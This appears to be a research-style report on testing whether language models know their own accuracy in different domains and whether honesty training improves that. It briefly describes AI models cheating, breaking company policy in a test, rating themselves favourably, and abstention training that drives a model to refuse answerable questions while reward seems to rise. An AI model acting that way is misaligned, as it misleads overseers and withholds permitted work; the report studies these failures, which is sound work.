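Rouault, Dayan and Fleming (2019), in *Forming global estimates of self-performance from local confidence*, tested the first step. In one experiment, 29 people switched at random between two tasks, marked by different colours. In both, they judged which of two boxes held more dots. Each task was either easy or difficult, and came with or without feedback on whether they were right. After 24 trials, people chose the task they thought they had done better on, knowing that their bonus would depend on their results in it. They also rated their ability on both tasks.

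People got 85% right on easy tasks and 67% on difficult ones, with or without feedback. When neither task gave feedback, they still chose the easy one more often, by 28 percentage points, compared with 31 points when both gave feedback. Across the experiments, Rouault and colleagues found that people's confidence in single answers contributed to their overall estimates beyond what accuracy and speed explained. In a later brain-imaging study, *Formation of global self-beliefs in the human brain*, people formed sensible estimates without getting feedback or having to state their confidence along the way.

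However, people underrated themselves on tasks without feedback. Given a difficult task with feedback and an easy one without it, they chose the difficult task more often, although they had done worse on it. In the terms used for models, missing feedback lowered the level of people's estimates and, when only one of the tasks gave feedback, also distorted their shape. A language model could have a similar problem if its training included far more corrected answers in some subjects than in others.

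Human self-estimates are not always a high standard for models to meet. In *Reliable, rapid, and remote measurement of metacognitive bias*, about 3,400 people gave overall ratings of their performance after a round of a dot-counting task. These ratings had almost no correlation with accuracy (.03), though people with easier versions rated themselves slightly higher. *Metacognition about the past and future* found that people's predictions before a trial were less well calibrated than their judgments afterwards, and followed changes in their performance less closely. A model's claim about a domain is also a prediction, and in a new conversation the model has no recent attempts to look back on.

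A tester can avoid this problem by having the model answer questions in each domain and averaging its confidence. The questions don't need an answer key, so this takes less work than grading. Bhattacharyya and colleagues had 12 models rate their confidence, effort and other qualities after answering. They also compared the average ratings for each of the 38 tasks with accuracy.

On the standard tasks, the rank correlation between average confidence and accuracy ranged from −.02 to .70 and was significant for seven of the 12 models. Models also reported more effort on tasks where they were less accurate, and this relationship was significant for 11 of the 12. Effort may have done better partly because 37% of all confidence ratings were at the top of the scale, which left little room to distinguish tasks a model did well from tasks it did very well. Only 6% of effort ratings were at the corresponding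 extreme.

Effort ratings can rank domains, but an effort of 7 out of 10 doesn't translate into an accuracy, so we can't calculate a level error for them. The models also ranked the tasks by effort in much the same order, so the ratings may reflect what is hard for models in general.

Better calibration doesn't guarantee a better ranking of tasks. *Self-Preservation in Language Models* (Cho, Chunara and Behrouz, 2026) averaged the probability that each of three small Qwen models gave to its chosen option on seven multiple-choice tasks.

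| Model | Average gap between confidence and accuracy | AUROC for single answers | Rank correlation across tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 32.8 points | .681 | .679 |
| Qwen3-4B | 23.5 points | .756 | .607 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 5.9 points | .787 | .857 |

Qwen3-4B was better calibrated than Qwen3-1.7B and better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones, but it ranked the tasks slightly less well. A 9-point gain in calibration can therefore leave the ranking no better, as we would expect if most of the gain was in the overall level of confidence. The slightly worse ranking isn't evidence that better calibration harms ranking, because with only seven tasks, swapping two neighbours in one ranking could account for the whole difference.

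### A claim or a short test

The obvious alternative to asking the model is to grade a few of its answers. If its real accuracy in a subject is 70%, then 20 questions give an estimate with a standard error of √(.7 × .3 / 20) = .10, or 10 points. The average miss is a little smaller:

| Graded questions in the subject | Average miss at 70% accuracy |
|---|---|
| 5 | 17 points |
| 10 | 11 points |
| 20 | 8 points |
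| 50 | 5 points |
| 100 | 4 points |

GPT-5.4's claims about its accuracy on MMLU-Pro were off by 24 points on average, so grading five questions per category would have given the firm a better estimate. Cho and colleagues made a similar comparison using real answers. For Qwen3-4B, estimates from four graded questions per task were off by an average of 16.3 points, compared with 23.5 points for the model's average confidence. Qwen3.5-4B is much better calibrated, and its average confidence was off by only 5.9 points. That was more accurate than grading 16 questions, which gave an error of 7.1 points, but less accurate than grading 64, which gave an error of 3.7.

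A short test is much less useful for comparing subjects. With 20 questions in each of two subjects, the difference between the scores has a standard error of about 14 points. The firm would need about 170 questions per subject for a 10-point gap to be twice its standard error.

The firm can also combine the model's claims with the test results. It first uses all its graded answers to correct the claims for being too high or too low overall. This takes few questions from each subject because the answers from every subject are pooled. Then it averages each corrected claim with the test result for that subject, giving more weight to whichever is usually more accurate. If both are typically off by 10 points, and their errors are unrelated, the average is off by about 7. To get that accuracy from testing alone, the firm would have to grade another 20 questions in that subject.

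This saves the most work when there are too many domains to test. Suppose the firm handles patents in 200 technical fields. Testing 20 questions in each would mean writing and grading 4,000. Instead, the firm could ask the model how accurate it is in each of the 200 fields, choose 40 fields at random and grade 20 answers in each. If the model's claims predict its accuracy in those 40 fields better than assuming the same average for every field, the firm can use the claims for the other 160, after correcting for overall overconfidence or underconfidence and shrinking any exaggerated differences between fields. If they don't, the firm should assume average accuracy in the untested fields and add tests where a mistake would do the most harm.

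## Checking whether the claim is about this model or about models in general

Even if the model's claims predict its accuracy in the 40 fields the firm tests, they may not reflect any self-knowledge. A model's claim that it is weaker at formal logic than at history may only repeat the general point that language models are weak at formal logic, which the model could have learned from text about AI. Such a claim would be right for most models but wrong for one that was good at logic.

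### Controls for generic knowledge

In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar compare models' predictions about themselves with several alternatives that need no self-knowledge. The firm can make the same comparisons with its own model.

For the consensus baseline, the firm predicts the model's accuracy in each domain by averaging the measured accuracy of other models. It should exclude near-copies, such as the same model with reasoning switched on, because their results would reveal the model's own. If the baseline predicts the model's profile at least as well as the model's claims do, asking the model did not improve the prediction.

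The firm can also ask the model how accurate "capable AI agents in general" would be in each domain, keeping the rest of the question the same. If the model knows something particular about itself, its answers about itself should match its own results better than its answers about agents in general do.

Other models' answers about themselves provide a similar check. If they match the results of the firm's model as well as its own answers do, all the models are probably describing the same typical assistant. An average of many models' answers has an unfair advantage, because averaging cancels much of the error in each. It is fairer to score each model's answers against every model's results, one pair at a time, and see whether the answers best match the results of the model that gave them.

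A model that has seen some of its past results may predict the rest well simply because those results are informative. To check this, evaluators can show the same results to a different model and ask it to predict the first model's remaining results.

Finally, the firm needs a noise ceiling, which is the correlation that perfect self-knowledge would reach given the errors in the measured accuracies. Suppose real accuracy varies across domains with a standard deviation of 15 points, and each measurement has a standard error of 8 points, as it would with 20 questions at 85% accuracy. The reliability, or the share of the measured variance that is real, is then 15² / (15² + 8²) = .78. The ceiling is the square root of the reliability, .88, so a claimed profile that correlates at .44 with the results reaches half the ceiling. Blandfort and Pawar estimate reliability by simulating each set of results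 twice and correlating the two, and they drop any set with a reliability below .5.

### What a claim adds to the consensus

A partial correlation measures how well claims track accuracy once we remove what the consensus baseline already predicts:

partial correlation = (r_ca − r_cb × r_ab) / √((1 − r_cb²) × (1 − r_ab²))

Here r_ca is the correlation between claims and accuracy, r_cb between claims and baseline, and r_ab between accuracy and baseline. Suppose accuracy correlates at .40 with the claims and at .80 with the baseline. If the claims also correlate at .50 with the baseline, the partial correlation is zero, and the claims add nothing to the baseline as a predictor of accuracy. If they correlate at only .20 with the baseline, the partial correlation is .41, so the claims contain information that the other models' results lack.

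That information may not be self-knowledge. A baseline built from a few models misses some of what is true of models in general, and a claim that contains the missing information can make the partial correlation positive. So a positive partial correlation doesn't prove self-knowledge, though it is necessary for it.

### Results for MMLU subjects

Blandfort and Pawar tested six small or mid-sized models and three larger ones (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro). They ran the larger ones with and without reasoning and counted each version separately, which makes 12 models. Eight of their nine evaluations measure behaviour, such as giving in when a user pushes back. The ninth, Capability, measures accuracy on 20 questions in each of 57 MMLU subjects, and these are the average correlations for the 23 subjects held back for the final test:

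| Source of the prediction | Information provided | Correlation with measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The model, about itself | Description of the test | .06 |
| The model, about AI agents in general | Description of the test | .10 |
| The model, about itself | Its results in other subjects | .10 |
| Outside analyst (Claude Sonnet 4) | The same results | .19 |
| The model, about itself | The test questions | .43 |
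| The model, about AI agents in general | The test questions | .40 |
| Other models, each about itself, averaged | The test questions | .62 |
| Consensus baseline | Other models' results | .83 |

When models saw the questions, it made almost no difference whether they were predicting their own accuracy or that of AI agents in general. The .62 for other models' answers is partly due to averaging. In the fairer comparison of single pairs, a model's answers correlated at .43 with its own results and at .40 with another model's results. This gap of .03 had been .17 on the subjects used for development, so the early sign of self-knowledge mostly disappeared in the final test.

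The analyst may have done better than the models because it is a better forecaster. Blandfort and Pawar therefore had six models read their own records and one another's across five evaluations. The models predicted their own remaining results no better than they predicted other models' (.24 versus .25).

The generic question is an imperfect control, however. In a further experiment on the development subjects, Blandfort and Pawar showed models the questions and asked them to predict how another model, identified by name, would do. The predictions fitted the predicting model's own results slightly better than the named model's (.28 against .21). A model probably judges a question's difficulty partly by working on it, so its own strengths affect its predictions even when it is asked about other models. Both the .43 and the .40 could therefore include some information about the model itself.

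Claims made from a description alone had an average partial correlation of .04 with measured results across all nine evaluations (interval −.06 to .14). For predictions made after seeing the questions or opening situations, the average was .12 (.05 to .20), but this came mainly from the evaluations of demographic bias and of giving in to pushback.

### How much there was to know

Models can only show self-knowledge where they differ from one another. To estimate how much they do, Blandfort and Pawar calculate

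model-specific share = 1 − (correlation with the baseline / noise ceiling)²

Subjects that are hard for one model are mostly hard for the others, so only about 4% of the reliable variation in Capability is specific to a particular model. A model's knowledge about itself, as distinct from models in general, can only concern that 4%.

The true share could be larger. The simulated noise treats each model's 20 questions per subject as a separate random draw, but all the models answered the same questions. If a subject's questions happened to be easy, every model did well on them. The baseline can predict this shared effect, but the ceiling is calculated as if it were unpredictable noise. If we treat the questions as fixed and assume that a model would answer them the same way again, the ceiling is close to 1 and the share is about 1 − .83² = .31. However, that figure includes quirks about single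 questions, which are weak evidence about a subject. Blandfort and Pawar use the shares only to rank the evaluations, and Capability ranks lowest.

For a user, generic knowledge may be enough. The patent firm wants to know whether physics answers need more checking than legal ones, and a correct claim is equally useful whether it describes this model or most models. But in that case, other models' published results are a much better source than the model's own claims. Generic claims stop being useful when the firm has to choose between two models, or when it uses a version trained on patents, whose strengths may differ from the usual ones.

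The small share also makes the Capability result weak evidence about whether models can introspect, because even a model with perfect insight could hardly have beaten the baseline. An evaluation in which models played airline agents and were tempted to break company policy is more informative, because about 97% of the reliable variation was specific to the model. The claims models made from a description correlated at only .01 with what they did, and the predictions they made from the opening situation correlated at .11. But each correlation used only seven types of situation, and a model may fail to predict a long conversation for reasons unrelated to self-knowledge.

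Naming the model did change the level of its predictions. When models had only a description of the MMLU test, they predicted accuracies 7 points higher for themselves than for AI agents in general. When they could see the questions, the difference was 2 points. On six evaluations where a high rate means bad behaviour, naming the model lowered its predictions by 15 points on average. Blandfort and Pawar interpret both changes as a bias in the models' own favour. The evidence for this is weaker for accuracy, since a model that is better than most would be right to rate itself higher. When models had only the description, their predictions about themselves were 8 points too low, but closer to the truth than their predictions about agents in general.

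### The dispute over privileged access

These controls are part of a wider dispute about whether models have privileged access to themselves, meaning information that an outside observer with the same evidence lacks. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) made the best-known case that they do. The researchers trained models to predict simple properties of their own replies, such as the second character or whether a number would be even, then trained a second model on the same facts about the first. Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, a stronger model, predicted Llama's correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o predicted its own behaviour correctly 49.4% of the time, and Llama predicted GPT-4o's correctly 36.6% of the time. More training data did not close the gap.

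Binder and colleagues also retrained GPT-4o to behave differently, without giving it new examples of self-prediction. Its predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7%. Binder and colleagues suggest that the model simulates its reply and then reads off the property it was asked to predict. This would explain why the models failed to predict features of longer outputs, such as the main character in a story they would write. It would also limit how far the result applies to claims about domains, because a model's accuracy in physics depends on hundreds of answers and the model can't read it off one simulated reply.

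Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, object that a model may predict itself best only because no other model is as similar to it. They compared 21 open models, including some that differed only in the random numbers used to start their training. For each model, they measured which of two sentences it found more probable and asked it which was more grammatical. A model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than would be expected from its similarity to other models. They did not train the models to predict themselves, so the result doesn't directly contradict Binder and colleagues' result. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that models are better at modelling themselves than other models, but argues that these experiments don't show any awareness of their own processing.

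Later tests have not settled the matter. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B learned to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their answers, but each predicted its own answers no better than the other model did after training on the same data. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) proposes that a model should have to outperform another model given the same prompt and output, and applies this test to guessing the temperature used to generate a sentence. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), models guessed their own temperature no better than that of other models. However, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanations of its behaviour helped outsiders predict that behaviour more than other models' explanations did, even when the other models were stronger. *Agentic Large Language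 Models* (2026), an overview of the field, calls the evidence mixed.

### Tests of whether a model knows it will be right

*Generalized Correctness Models* (Xiao, Patil and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model can predict its own competence better than another model can. Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B were each trained to predict, from an MMLU question alone, whether Llama would answer it correctly. Llama's predictions were right 77.6% of the time and Qwen's 78.2%. Xiao and colleagues take this as evidence that Llama had no special knowledge of itself. But Llama's accuracy on MMLU was 78.3%, so predicting success every time would have done just as well, and the comparison shows little about either model. When the models were also given the answer being judged, Qwen predicted both models' correctness better than Llama did, which Xiao and colleagues attribute to Qwen knowing more of the right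 answers. Any advantage Llama had from judging its own answers was therefore smaller than the benefit of knowing more.

Other researchers use probes, which are simple classifiers like the one Xi and colleagues trained, to predict from a model's internal activations just before it answers whether it will be right. Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, trained such probes on TriviaQA. The probes also predicted success on questions about cities, birth years and Olympic medals better than the models' stated confidence did, but they were of little use on school mathematics problems. The researchers also compared the probes with classifiers that saw only a numerical summary of the question's text, but they did not try another model's activations, which might have predicted success equally well.

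*Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz et al., 2026) made that comparison with three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. On full test sets, probes of a model's own activations had no reliable advantage over probes of another model's. But pairs of models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions, so a sign that one would succeed usually applied to the other too. Ashuach and colleagues therefore looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On those questions, probes of a model's own activations predicted its success slightly better for factual questions, mostly by .015 to .035 AUROC averaged over layers, but had no advantage in mathematics.

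This fits the idea that each model remembers different facts, while a hard mathematics problem is hard for every model. The advantage is probably exaggerated, because on these questions any sign of the other model's own success predicts the wrong outcome. A probe also shows only that the information exists, and the model may be unable to report it. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) found that, for written answers, ten simple features of the visible text predicted correctness at least as well as the model's internal states.

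*Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) uses neither probes nor self-reports. In its Delegate Game, a model could answer each question itself or pass it to a teammate, and the goal was to maximize the team's correct answers. A model that knows its limits should pass on the questions it would get wrong. Ackerman compared each model's choices with its results on an earlier test, controlling for visible signs of difficulty such as topic, length and human difficulty ratings. Many of the 17 models showed some ability to delegate this way, and newer ones tended to do better, but no partial correlation was above .3. The correlation between choosing to delegate and the model's uncertainty, measured from its token probabilities, reached nearly .5 for the best model.

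Unlike Ashuach and colleagues, Ackerman found no difference between factual and reasoning questions. Ackerman's controls didn't include other models' results, so a model could have done well just by identifying which questions are hard for language models in general, as in Barkan and colleagues' coding experiment. In later slides, Ackerman (2026) acknowledges that surface cues and knowledge from training remain possible explanations.

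### What a decisive test would need

A decisive test needs models whose strengths nobody could guess. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) describes such a test for preferences. Researchers trained models to make choices using randomly chosen weights for how much each feature of an option should matter, then asked the models to report those weights. Ordinary models could not guess the weights, and their reports correlated with the true values at only .10 and −.01.

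A tester could do the same with domains by making 20 copies of one model and tossing a coin for each to decide whether to make it stronger in law or in physics. Suppose the law copies get 80% right in law and 60% in physics, and the physics copies get the reverse. With 100 questions per domain, the measured gap has a standard error of about 6 points, so the 20-point difference is easy to confirm. The tester then asks each copy, in a new conversation, which domain it is better at. Copies that only repeat what is true of models in general will be right about half the time, and there is only about a 2% chance that 15 or more of the 20 would be right by luck.

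The copies could still work out their strengths from their training. Binder and colleagues describe a model that says it is bad at three-digit multiplication. If its training included many corrections of its multiplication, another model could conclude the same from seeing them, so the statement wouldn't demonstrate introspection. The tester should therefore show each copy's training examples to an untrained copy and ask it to predict the trained copy's stronger domain. Only an advantage over these predictions would count as privileged access. Even then, as *Can LLMs Introspect?* notes about the preference experiment, the model may just be recalling a fact about itself that it learned in training. The firm could rely on such a fact while it stayed accurate, but further training might change the model's strengths and make the fact outdated.

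The firm can run a version of this check without training anything. It splits its graded questions in each field in half and uses one half to find the fields where its model's results differ most from the consensus baseline. It then checks whether, in those fields, the model's claims differ from the baseline in the same direction as its results on the other half do. The halves must be separate because some fields will look unusual only by luck.

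## How to test whether honesty training improves domain self-knowledge

Suppose the patent firm finds that its model's claims predict the model's accuracy no better than other models' results do. The supplier then offers a version with honesty training, which rewards a model for stating its uncertainty or limits truthfully. The new version declines more physics questions and gives fewer wrong answers. It may have learned that it is weak in physics, or it may have become more cautious in every subject or better at physics.

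### Why ordinary grading pays for guessing

Most benchmarks give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. An answer with probability p of being right earns p points on average, and "I don't know" earns none, so guessing scores higher even when p is 1%. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) make this argument in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* and find right-or-wrong grading in nine of ten popular benchmarks. Training with the same rule also rewards guessing, and it doesn't reward accurate confidence reports, because a right answer earns 1 point whether the model states 55% or 100%.

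They suggest telling the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. The average score for answering is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

This is above zero exactly when p is above t. A threshold of 90% needs a penalty of 9 points. (Kalai and colleagues list a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 75%, but their formula gives 3.)

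### Four kinds of honesty training

| Training | What it rewards |
|---|---|
| Declining | +1 for a right answer, 0 for declining, minus a penalty for a wrong answer |
| Scored confidence | y − (q − y)², where q is the stated confidence and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one |
| Supervised confidence | Imitating examples whose confidence matches the model's own success rate |
| Confession | An honest report, after the answer, of what was wrong with it |

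*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses rewards to encourage a model to decline questions it is likely to get wrong. A wrong answer loses 1 point, so declining scores better on average when the chance of being right is below 50%. Wei and colleagues compare this with a version of an older method that uses examples instead of rewards. They sample 256 answers to each training question, and if none is right, they train the model to reply "I don't know". A model that gets a question right only 1% of the time has a 92% chance of getting it right at least once in 256 attempts, so it would usually learn to answer that question. *Purging the Gray Zone* (2026) notes that training on such examples can leave a model too cautious or still too willing to answer.

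Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, score stated confidence. The model gets a point for a right answer, minus the Brier score for that answer. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the average reward is

p − [p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²] = p² − (q − p)²

As with the Brier score itself, the model does best by stating the true probability, which makes the last term zero. That leaves p², which is larger for answers that are more likely to be right, so the model should also give its best answer. If its answer has a 60% chance of being right, the model earns .36 on average by stating 60% and .20 by stating 100%.

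The reward needs both parts because, with the Brier penalty alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating 0% confidence. Damani and colleagues point out that the logarithmic score, which is also proper, can favor wrong answers even when right answers get a point, because its penalties have no upper limit. With natural logarithms, an honest answer with a 50% chance of being right and a stated confidence of 50% scores −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence scores 0. The wrong answer scores higher until the honest answer's chance of being right reaches about 65%. The more recent *RL-ARC* (2026) keeps the Brier version and also uses the model's stated confidence in its reasoning.

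Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, train with confidence targets derived from repeated sampling. Each training example pairs the model's most common answer to a question with a confidence based on how often answers with that level of agreement are right. If answers with 80% agreement are right 65% of the time, the target is about 65%. The answers are the model's own, right or wrong, so this training shouldn't teach it new facts.

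*Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (2022) set each confidence target to the model's success rate on that type of arithmetic question. In one example, the answer correctly rounds 57,368 to 57,400, but the confidence given is 19%. Such targets can teach a model which types of question it finds hard, but not which of its answers within a type are wrong.

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes training a model to report which instructions an answer should have followed, whether it followed them, and what was uncertain. A separate judge scores the report only for honesty, and this score doesn't affect the reward for the answer, so the model isn't penalized for admitting a fault. In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (2026), Barak, Wu and colleagues argue that honesty is the easiest way to earn a high score for the report, because a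 model that cheated can show how it did so. They add that confessions fail more often when the model was confused than when it misbehaved on purpose. Confessions are therefore less useful to the patent firm, because a model that gets a physics question wrong often hasn't noticed the mistake.

### What a higher reward can leave unchanged

When the reward depends on a model's stated confidence, training can raise the reward without making that confidence any better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Suppose a model gets 60% of physics questions right and always states 95% confidence. Its average reward is .24. If training makes it state 60% every time, the reward rises to .36, but the Type 2 AUROC stays at .50.

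More generally, suppose training replaces every confidence c in a domain with f(c), where f is strictly increasing. Two lines show what happens:

1. If a right answer has confidence a and a wrong one has confidence b, then f(a) is above, equal to or below f(b) exactly when a is above, equal to or below b, so every pair counts as before and the AUROC stays the same.
2. Accuracy stays the same too, so bias changes by the mean of f(c) minus the mean of c.

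For example, the model that gave 65 legal answers a confidence of 90% and 35 others a confidence of 60% might learn to state their squares, 81% and 36%. Its average confidence would fall from 79.5% to 65%, but its AUROC would still be .75. The proof doesn't cover rounding, which can turn different confidences into ties and so change the AUROC.

Training can also teach the model one offset per domain. Suppose its confidence averages 75% in both law and physics, but its accuracy is 90% in law and 60% in physics. It learns to add 15 points in law and subtract 15 in physics. Adding a constant keeps the confidences within a domain in the same order, so the AUROC within each domain doesn't change as long as no confidence is capped at 0% or 100%. But the averages now match the accuracies, and with equal numbers of questions in each domain, between-domain sensitivity rises from .50 to .86.

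All the model has learned is two numbers, and they are no help in chemistry if the training left chemistry out.

### Why more refusals can look like self-knowledge

Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 physics questions right when it has to answer them all. When it may decline, it gives these results:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Declined, would have been wrong | 12 of 40 | 34 of 40 |
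| Declined, would have been right | 4 of 60 | 30 of 60 |
| Wrong answers given | 28 | 6 |
| Accuracy on the questions it answers | 67% | 83% |

After training, the model declines questions far more readily but is no better at choosing which ones to decline, even though it seems to know its limits much better. We can show this by counting a declined question as a hit if the model would have got it wrong, and as a false alarm if it would have got it right. By this scoring, d′ is about 1.0 both before and after training, while the criterion falls from 1.0 to −.5.

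Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, use the same formulas to study when models decide to act. Two of their models had almost the same accuracy (.65 and .64) on a test of when to use a tool, but one rarely used the tool and the other used it most of the time. One form of training moved the criterion without significantly changing sensitivity.

A model can improve its score just by declining more often, even when the score penalises needless refusals. The honesty score in *Alignment for Honesty* (2023) averages the share of unknown questions that a model declines and the share of known questions that it doesn't decline. In the example, caution alone raises this score from .62 to .68.

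The d′ calculation assumes bell curves of equal width, which is doubtful when it compares right answers with wrong ones. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) offers a safer method, which is to compare models at equal coverage, the share of questions answered. The trained model answers 36 of the 100 questions, so the firm can have the original model answer all 100, keep its 36 most confident answers and count the mistakes. If six of those are wrong, the same number as for the trained model, the training did no better than a confidence cutoff on the original model.

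If the trained model makes fewer mistakes at the same coverage, Zhang and colleagues separate two possible reasons:

wrong answers left = wrong answers before − net number corrected − number withheld

In the example, this is 40 − 0 − 34 = 6. A model that corrects more of its answers has improved at the task. If it instead withholds more wrong answers at the same coverage, it has improved at choosing what to decline. The comparison has to hold coverage fixed because even withholding answers at random leaves fewer wrong ones. Wei and colleagues claim that their model refuses more often because it really recognizes what it doesn't know, and this kind of comparison can test that claim.

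Training with penalties can also make a model much more cautious than intended. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) proves that, under certain conditions, such training can push a model towards refusing everything, including questions it could answer. This can happen when answering every question would lose points on average and the training lowers a tendency to answer that is shared across all questions. As the model answers less often, the reward has less effect on it, and so does the term that normally keeps it close to its original behaviour. Meanwhile, the average reward rises from below zero towards zero, so the training appears to be improving the model.

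A common training method, which samples several attempts at a question and rescales their rewards by how much they vary, can also cancel the intended penalty. If seven of eight attempts decline and one is wrong, the wrong attempt gets a rescaled score of −2.6 whether the penalty was 1 point or 9. Once answers are rare, a penalty meant to set the confidence threshold for answering at 90% therefore sets it at 50%. Che and colleagues recommend requiring an answer and a confidence every time, training the confidence with a proper scoring rule, and applying a cutoff only when people use the model. This also makes testing easier, because the firm can see the answers that the cutoff would withhold.

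### Designing the test

The firm should test the model on the same questions before and after training, and keep those questions out of the training data. Reusing the questions reduces noise. If a domain's AUROCs before and after training correlate at .5, the firm needs about 140 errors in that domain to detect a rise of .05. Detecting a gap of the same size between two domains takes twice as many errors in each.

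The test should also use the same prompt and number format before and after training. *Represented but misread* (2026) asked models whether texts were written by AI, and told them that either 20% or 80% of the texts were. Changing that figure moved the criterion in 48 of 72 comparisons, so the effect of a new prompt could easily be mistaken for an effect of training. The number format can matter too. Cacioli chose science as the domain to train after measuring a model in a compressed format, where science was a weak domain, but could only test the trained versions in the 16-bit format. By the same measure, science was not a weak domain in that format.

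Both versions should first answer every question and state their confidence in each answer, so that refusals don't affect the accuracy and AUROC the firm measures in each domain. The firm can then repeat the questions and allow both versions to decline. If accuracy differs between the versions, the firm needs to correct the AUROCs for difficulty, as it would when comparing domains.

Some domains have to stay out of the training completely. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites earlier work in which models that had learned to decline questions struggled to decline them in new domains. Leaving out a dataset may not be enough to exclude a domain. Steyvers and colleagues trained models on exam questions, school mathematics and trivia, then tested them on separate medical, legal and truthfulness datasets. But the exam questions came from MMLU-Pro, which includes health, so medicine was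 not entirely new to the models. To hold out physics, for example, the firm should remove the physics questions from every training dataset.

The firm also needs control versions of the model. Cacioli trained one version on science, one on all four domains and one on geography, each with 651 examples, and compared their results in science. If training on geography helps in science as much as training on science does, the benefit doesn't depend on learning about science. The model may have become better at judging its answers in general, or it may only state its confidence differently. The firm can use the AUROC to tell which. Another useful control gets the same training without the honesty reward, so that the firm doesn't mistake the effect of extra training for an effect of the reward. OpenAI made this kind of comparison between its confession model and one that had no confession training.

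It also helps to ask for a kind of judgment that the model didn't practise in training. Steyvers and colleagues show a model two questions and ask which one it is more likely to answer correctly. The model doesn't have to give a number, so it gains nothing if it has only learned to state lower confidence. Both questions should come from the same domain, or the model could choose by subject alone.

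Finally, the firm asks both versions for domain claims in new conversations, covering trained and held-out domains, and compares the claims with measured accuracy and the consensus baseline. After seeing many refusals in physics during training, a model might claim to be weak in physics whether or not it is. In a similar check for single questions, Kumaran and colleagues included each question's difficulty and a numerical summary of its wording when they analysed which questions models declined.

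### Reading the results

| Accuracy when it must answer | AUROC within domains | Differences between domains in confidence and claims | Refusals | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | Same, though confidence may fall everywhere | More, but no fewer errors at equal coverage | Caution |
| Same | Higher | Same | Fewer errors at equal coverage | Item sensitivity: judging single answers |
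| Same | Same | Closer to the real differences in accuracy | More in weak domains, fewer in strong ones | Domain knowledge |
| Higher | Same once corrected for difficulty | Any | Any | Competence |

Several of these can change at once, and an increase in competence is especially easy to mistake for better self-assessment. The earlier model knew the answers to 20 of 100 two-choice physics questions and guessed the other 80. If training teaches it another 20 answers, its accuracy rises from 60% to 70% and its AUROC from .67 to .79. The model could already tell when it was guessing, so its AUROC rises only because it guesses less often.

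The firm needs the held-out domains and the consensus baseline to interpret a change in domain self-knowledge. If confidence and claims improve only in the trained domains, the model has probably learned to adjust its confidence by a fixed amount in each one. If they also improve in held-out domains, but only as much as the baseline would predict, the model may have learned where language models are usually weak. The firm has evidence that the model learned something about itself only if its claims now predict how its results in held-out domains differ from the baseline, and the original model's claims did not.

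## What training experiments have found

Other developers trained models to report their confidence before the supplier did. Their published results give the patent firm some idea of whether such training makes a model more cautious, better at judging single answers, or able to tell which domains it is weak in. Most of the experiments measured calibration or sensitivity, and very few included questions to the model about whole domains.

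### Ordinary training makes models overconfident

Models have usually gone through several other kinds of training before a developer adds honesty training. A base model has only learned to predict text. It is then trained on example answers (instruction tuning), then on people's preferences between answers, and often also with rewards for solving problems whose answers a program can check.

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) measured confidence in three ways and found that instruction-tuned models were significantly worse calibrated than base models. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that tuned models are more confident in an answer when it appears as their own than when a user suggests it.

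*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) followed one family of 8-billion-parameter Llama models through all these stages. Confident errors were most common after the last stage, training with rewards for checkable answers. Their rate was then 3.83%, which was 13.7 times the base model's rate and 37% higher than the rate after preference training. But confident errors increase whenever a model becomes more confident about everything, so this is evidence of bias, not of lost sensitivity.

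Damani and colleagues trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They rewarded one version only for right answers and another for accurate confidence as well. They tested both versions on HotpotQA and on six other sets of questions, from trivia to mathematics.

| Version | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA AUROC | HotpotQA ECE | Other tests, accuracy | Other tests, AUROC | Other tests, ECE |
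|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | .54 | 53 points | 53.3% | .54 | 40 points |
| Rewarded for right answers | 63.0% | .50 | 37 points | 53.9% | .50 | 46 points |
| Also rewarded for accurate confidence | 62.1% | .69 | 3 points | 56.2% | .68 | 21 points |

With the ordinary reward, the ECE on HotpotQA fell by 16 points, but only because accuracy rose even more than confidence. The model's Brier score was .37, the same as its error rate, which is what a model scores if it states 100% confidence every time. On the other tests, where accuracy barely changed, the ECE got worse. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) also warns that ECE can fall during training simply because accuracy improves.

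After training with the ordinary reward, the model still had information about which answers were wrong, but its stated confidence did not reflect it. On HotpotQA, the average probability of the answer's tokens separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of .72, while the stated confidence was at chance.

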